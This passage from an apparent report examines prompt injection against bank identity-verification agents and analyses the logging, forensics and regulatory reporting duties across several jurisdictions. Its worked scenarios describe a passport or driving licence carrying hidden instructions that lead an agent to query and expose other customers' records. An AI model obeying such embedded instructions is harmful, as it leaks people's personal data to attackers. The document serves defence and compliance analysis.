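Suppose a bank gives the model database access (Design B) but hasn't yet restricted it to one customer's rows. The bank has a log, a decoy and a separate credential for each application, but its proxy can only record traffic, not withhold results.

1. An applicant uploads a passport image with a hidden note. The bank stores the original image and gives the agent a credential for this application.
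2. The agent reads the OCR text and requests the ten most recent passports. The log links the query to the applicant's document.
3. One of the ten rows is the decoy, which triggers an alert.
4. Before the alert takes effect, the agent writes four customers' details into the applicant's authority field, and she opens the confirmation page.
5. Software withdraws the credential, freezes the application and blocks the page. No person has been involved yet.
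6. An investigator opens the image and the log entry side by side, finds the note, and rules out an innocent cause such as an engineer's test.
7. The bank sends all new documents to staff or to a model without tools, because another applicant could use the same weakness.
8. Investigators copy the logs and the altered record before anyone corrects it, and then search older applications for similar notes.

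To learn which customers the attack exposed, they need:

- the original image and the exact text that the model received
- the customer numbers of the rows that each query returned, because running a query for "recent" passports again the next day would give different rows
- every value the agent wrote, including any it later overwrote
- what the bank sent to the applicant's device, with times, and any emails or messages
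- any copies of the note in shared memory, or in records that other agents read
- other applications from the same device or face, or with similar text
- the agent's instructions, model version and permissions at the time

In this example, the agent read nine real customers' records and the decoy, but the applicant saw four. Without a record of the page, the bank would know only that she might have seen those four. Without the query results, it couldn't rule out that earlier uploads had exposed other customers, so it might have to treat everyone in the table as possibly affected. That also affects what the bank must report. If the attacker used a stolen passport, the name on the application may belong to another victim.

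### What review and logging cost

Having people review every application is expensive. At 40 seconds each, roughly the time Hossain's volunteers took with a full log, a bank with 100,000 applications a month would need about 1,100 hours of work, or seven full-time jobs. Reviewing a real file takes longer than making a single yes-or-no decision. Reviewing 1% of applications would take about 11 hours, but reviewers would not see any attacks in the other 99%. Review also delays honest applicants. Someone who applies at 11 p.m. may wait until the next morning, and some applicants will go to another bank.

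Logs are themselves a security risk. A log with the full output of every tool call contains copies of passport details, and possibly of the customer records an attacker was trying to steal. It may also outlast the original records. A bank can reduce the risk by logging the customer numbers of returned rows instead of their contents, and by linking to the stored document image instead of copying it. Investigators would then need a history of the database to see what those rows contained at the time, so the bank would have to protect that history too. The agent's own writes are worth keeping in full, in encrypted storage that few people can open, because they show what an attacker could have read.

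The log also contains the attacker's hidden instructions, so an AI agent that investigators ask to summarise it will read them too. That agent should have no tools and no access to customer records beyond the log.

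## What regulators require of financial firms

No binding financial rule in the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore or Hong Kong appears to mention prompt injection. General duties still cover it, because firms in all five places must protect customers' data, supervise their suppliers and report serious incidents. A firm can't pass these duties to a model. *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Raymond Chan, head of enforcement and anti-money-laundering at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said the banking regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a failure in its controls.

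Laws, supervisory guidance and voluntary standards differ in how far they bind financial firms. Regulators can penalise a firm for breaking the law. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what its examiners look for. Firms can ignore voluntary standards, but an examiner may still use one to judge whether a firm's security was reasonable.

### Binding law in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers all of a firm's information technology, so it applies to models that read identity documents. Firms must limit data access to what approved functions need, and they remain fully responsible for technology they buy from others.

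An agent that can read every customer's passport while handling one application at a time is hard to reconcile with the access rule, though no EU supervisor appears to have ruled on such a case. *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025), from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, explains how DORA applies to AI. BaFin calls for strict access controls and comprehensive logs of who reads and changes data, and it expects firms to test AI they buy to the same standard as AI they build. The guidance is non-binding, as PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* notes, but the DORA articles it explains are law.

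The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats a bank as a controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. An outside company that verifies identities for the bank is usually its processor. Both must keep the data secure, and the bank must use only the data it needs. A bank would struggle to defend giving a real agent as much access as TrendAI's test agent had.

EU anti-money-laundering rules are set by national laws based on a 2015 directive until 10 July 2027, when Regulation 2024/1624 replaces most of them. The new regulation allows firms to use AI in customer decisions, but a decision to accept or refuse a customer will need "meaningful human intervention". An EU bank using the AWS and IBM blueprint would probably have to change its automatic approvals. The rule concerns the decision about the applicant, so a firm could comply with it and still miss a leak of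 other people's records.

The regulation also requires firms to keep copies of identity documents for five years after the customer relationship ends. Any instruction hidden in a document stays on file for the same period, and an AI agent that reviews old files could read it.

The EU AI Act comes closer than any other binding rule to addressing prompt injection. Article 15 requires protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A model that only reads passports is probably not one. The high-risk list includes credit scoring but excludes fraud detection and biometric checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be. A bank that used the same model to assess creditworthiness would bring it under the high-risk rules.

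An amending regulation moved the start date of the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

### Binding law in the United States

The Customer Identification Program rule requires US banks to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and to form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. Banks can choose their method, including a language model, but they are responsible for the result.

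The rule requires a bank that relies on a document to keep a description of it, including details such as its type, number and expiry date, but doesn't require a copy. A bank that kept only the description would not have the image an investigator needs to find a note hidden in the document.

Separate data-security rules limit what the model can access. Banks follow the federal Interagency Guidelines on information security, which regulators can enforce even though they are called guidelines. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers many other financial firms, such as mortgage lenders and money transmitters. New York's cybersecurity regulation (Part 500) applies to firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), including state-chartered banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. It doesn't cover national banks, which a federal agency regulates.

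The table compares the main binding duties. A dash means that the law leaves the matter to other rules.

| Law | Access limits | Testing | Suppliers | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Only what approved functions need | At least yearly for systems behind critical functions | Contracts with set terms, including audit rights for critical functions | Logs of access and changes |
| GDPR | Only data the purpose needs | Regular tests of security measures | Written contract with each processor | A record of every breach |
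| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, from July 2027 | – | – | Supplier can't decide whether to accept a customer | Copies of documents for five years after the relationship ends |
| US customer identification rule | – | – | Bank answers for checks done on its behalf | Description of the document for five years |
| US bank security guidelines | Access controls, where appropriate | Regular tests of key controls | Contract must require safeguards | – |
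| FTC Safeguards Rule | Only what each user needs | Continuous monitoring, or yearly penetration tests with regular scans | Contract and periodic reassessment | Log of users' activity |
| New York Part 500 | Only what the job needs | Yearly penetration test | Written security policy for suppliers | Audit trails for three or five years |

Most access rules were written for employees, but they need little adaptation to cover an agent's service account. Row-level security or a narrow set of tools would be a natural way to comply. Design A meets these rules most easily.

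### Binding law in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong

Britain's Money Laundering Regulations let a firm outsource identity checks but keep it liable for any failure. The UK version of the GDPR requires firms to report most personal data breaches to the data protection regulator within 72 hours. The Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

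In Singapore, a bank must tell the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) within an hour of discovering an IT incident that severely affects its operations or services, and must explain the cause within 14 days. A data leak that doesn't disrupt the bank's operations or services might not meet that test. The bank would then have to report it under the country's data protection law, within three days of concluding that the breach affects 500 or more people or is likely to cause significant harm.

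Hong Kong's new law on critical infrastructure requires designated operators to report serious computer-security incidents within 12 hours and other incidents within 48 hours. RegAlert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Hong Kong* (2026) lists an HKMA code of practice for designated banks, dated 2 June 2026.

### A gap in US model-risk guidance

Model-risk guidance explains how a bank should build, check and monitor the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the framework US banks had used since 2011, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also one of the three, expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk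 Management Guidance* (2026).

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A language model that reads passports therefore fell outside the new guidance just as the old guidance ended, though the data-security rules still applied to it.

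The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a framework on 4 November 2026 for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), it covers a system's permissions, human approval for important decisions, records detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did, and ways to suspend it. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

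According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a modest model with write access to customer records deserves more scrutiny than a powerful one that only returns the fields it reads from an identity document.

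### Guidance in Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must be ready to list their AI systems and assess the risks by October 2027, and to test, monitor and control them by October 2028. Firms remain accountable for AI that a supplier runs for them. If a bank can't reduce the supplier's risk to an acceptable level, MAS wants it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance.

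In June 2026, Hong Kong's banking and securities regulators each sent firms a circular on AI and cybersecurity. HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) mainly covers criminals who use AI to attack banks. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares the two circulars. Both ask firms to fix software flaws faster, which would not stop an attack that uses instructions hidden on a passport.

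The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) circular also covers firms' own language models. According to Timothy Loh's *Circular to licensed corporations, SFC-licensed virtual asset service providers and associated entities*, it warns of adversarial attacks, data leakage and "system prompt override". The SFC expects firms to include these risks in their security and incident plans.

### The allied cyber agencies' advice on agents

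The most relevant official advice is the joint guidance on AI agents that cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand released on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and no financial regulator enforces it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) names indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent acts under its own trusted identity.

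The agencies recommend giving agents only the privileges each task needs, using credentials that expire, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Agents should also have no write access to logs.

The agencies go further than most financial regulators by advising that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The work of a KYC agent that can read customers' passport records is hard to describe as low-risk and non-sensitive. A bank that took the advice literally would keep Design A, which isn't an agent, and avoid Designs B and C. The advice applies to current technology. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to choose containment over efficiency.

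### Which texts name the attack

Several guidance documents and voluntary standards name prompt injection, but none of them appears to mention identity documents.

| Text | Force | Relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027, high-risk systems only | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" |
| BaFin guidance | Non-binding | "Prompt Injection", through web pages with hidden instructions |
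| SFC circular | Supervisory guidance | "system prompt override" |
| Allied cyber agencies | Advice | "indirect prompt injection", through sources such as web search |
| British code of practice for AI cybersecurity, 2025 | Voluntary | "indirect prompt injection" |
| OWASP list of risks for language models, 2025 | Voluntary | Input from outside sources "such as websites or files" |
| NIST profile for generative AI, 2024 | Voluntary | "injecting prompts into data likely to be retrieved" |

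Security advice from OWASP, a non-profit group, comes closest to addressing the passport case, because it covers files and an uploaded image is a file. OWASP also lists the risk of "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs. The cyber agencies recommend OWASP's lists for threat modelling but warn that existing frameworks may miss some attacks unique to AI agents.

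BaFin's mention appears in a case study about an assistant that helps employees write emails and presentations, and BaFin states that the case study sets no supervisory expectations. BaFin also warns there that attackers could use a language model to reach systems connected to it, and suggests that firms consider isolating the model and restricting its use in critical functions. In the main text, BaFin lists protection against "injection" attacks among established practices without specifying which kind.

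MAS named prompt injection in the draft of its guidelines, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

In the United States, the most specific advice comes from a lawyer, Alexander Boyd of Polsinelli. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports his recommendations for preparing for the OCC's framework. They include testing whether instructions in the content an agent reads can manipulate it. A bank could run this test with doctored passports, though the law does not explicitly require it.

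### When an outside provider leaks records

Suppose a bank pays an identity-verification company to read applicants' documents. The company's AI agent can query a shared table of past checks. An applicant uploads a driving licence containing hidden text that makes the agent show her the names and licence numbers of 800 of the bank's other customers. The company notices at 9:00 on Monday and tells the bank at 15:00. At 20:00, the bank concludes that the incident is reportable.

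The bank answers to its customers and regulators, and the company answers to the bank under their contract. If the company rents its language model from an AI developer that also handles the data, the company answers to the bank for that developer too. The table shows the deadlines for a bank in Frankfurt and for a state-chartered bank in New York.

| Step | Frankfurt | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Company tells the bank | Without undue delay (GDPR) | Immediately after discovery (state breach law) |
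| First report to the financial regulator | BaFin, by midnight on Monday | DFS, by 20:00 on Thursday |
| Later reports to that regulator | Update within 72 hours of the first report, final report within a month of the update | Updates as new facts emerge |
| Report to other authorities | State data protection authority, by 15:00 on Thursday | State attorney general and other state offices, when the bank tells customers |
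| Notice to customers | Without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Within 30 days of discovery |

The Frankfurt bank has the tighter schedule. DORA's rules give it four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major, and normally no more than 24 hours after learning of it. If classification takes longer than a day, the bank still has four hours from that decision. Theft of customer records would probably count as major, because the EU criteria give particular weight to malicious, unauthorised access that may cause data loss. Nobody had authorised the applicant to see other people's licences, although the bank might object that the agent used an approved login.

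The GDPR reporting deadline doesn't depend on that classification. The bank has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and EU data protection authorities treat a controller (here, the bank) as aware once its processor (the supplier) has told it. A slow supplier therefore delays the bank's deadline but also leaves customers uninformed for longer, which is a reason for the contract to set the supplier's notice period in hours. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

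New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires banks to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and its rule explicitly covers incidents at suppliers. Federal law also sets a 36-hour deadline, but only for incidents that materially disrupt a bank's operations or are likely to, so a leak that left every system running might not qualify. Under separate federal security guidance, banks should inform their regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorized access to sensitive customer information.

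Whether a bank must notify customers can also depend on the type of document leaked. New York's breach law and the federal guidance both list driving licence numbers among the details that can trigger a notice, but neither lists passport numbers. If the same agent had leaked only names and passport numbers, the New York bank might have had no duty under those two texts to tell customers. The GDPR covers any personal data, whichever document it comes from.

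A bank can't avoid its duties by showing that the company processing its customer data was at fault, but it may recover money from that company. Under the GDPR, an affected customer can claim full compensation from either one if both are responsible for the harm, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The company is liable to customers only if it broke its own duties as a processor or ignored the bank's instructions. New York's breach law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so customers there would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

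Banks therefore depend heavily on their contracts with suppliers. Boyd warns that a supplier can add AI features or change models under a contract that predates them, so a bank that signed up for ordinary OCR might not know that an agent now reads its customers' documents. He recommends terms that require notice of such changes and of incidents, give the bank audit rights, and assign liability for errors and unauthorised actions. The bank should also ask whether the supplier keeps each client's records separate. If it doesn't, one doctored licence could expose customers of several banks, and each bank would have to file its own reports.

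### What firms say they do

Supervisors have found wide use of AI, but their surveys contain little information about agents that read identity documents. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of firms said they used AI, but only 2% of the reported uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey is two years old, a long time for this technology. An older review by BaFin found that financial firms used language models mainly as assistants, such as internal chatbots, and that many generative AI projects were still pilots.

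In Hong Kong, HKMA (2026) told banks in June that a growing number of them were adopting or exploring a broader approach to monitoring suspicious activity as part of overhauling their anti-money-laundering systems. Banks with significant operations in the city had already submitted implementation plans, and the regulator arranged a workshop on agentic AI for the following day. This evidence concerns the monitoring of existing customers, not onboarding, and doesn't distinguish systems in use from those still being explored. The regulator has also run supervised trials of generative AI, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025) announced a report summarising the lessons for banks.

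Singapore's banking association published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI in March 2026. It includes a case study on extracting data from documents, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann (2026). The handbook is one of the few industry publications on a task close to KYC, but a case study can't show how many banks follow the handbook's advice.

The three US banking agencies have started asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. In the report, Michael Woodbridge of the advisory firm Grant Thornton says adoption is often moving faster than banks can put controls in place. His firm sells advice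 on such controls, and he gives no figures.

Goldman Sachs and Incore Bank have described human oversight of their KYC agents, but neither appears to have published the agents' database permissions or the results of testing the agents with hidden instructions. No financial regulator appears to have published how many banks run such tests.
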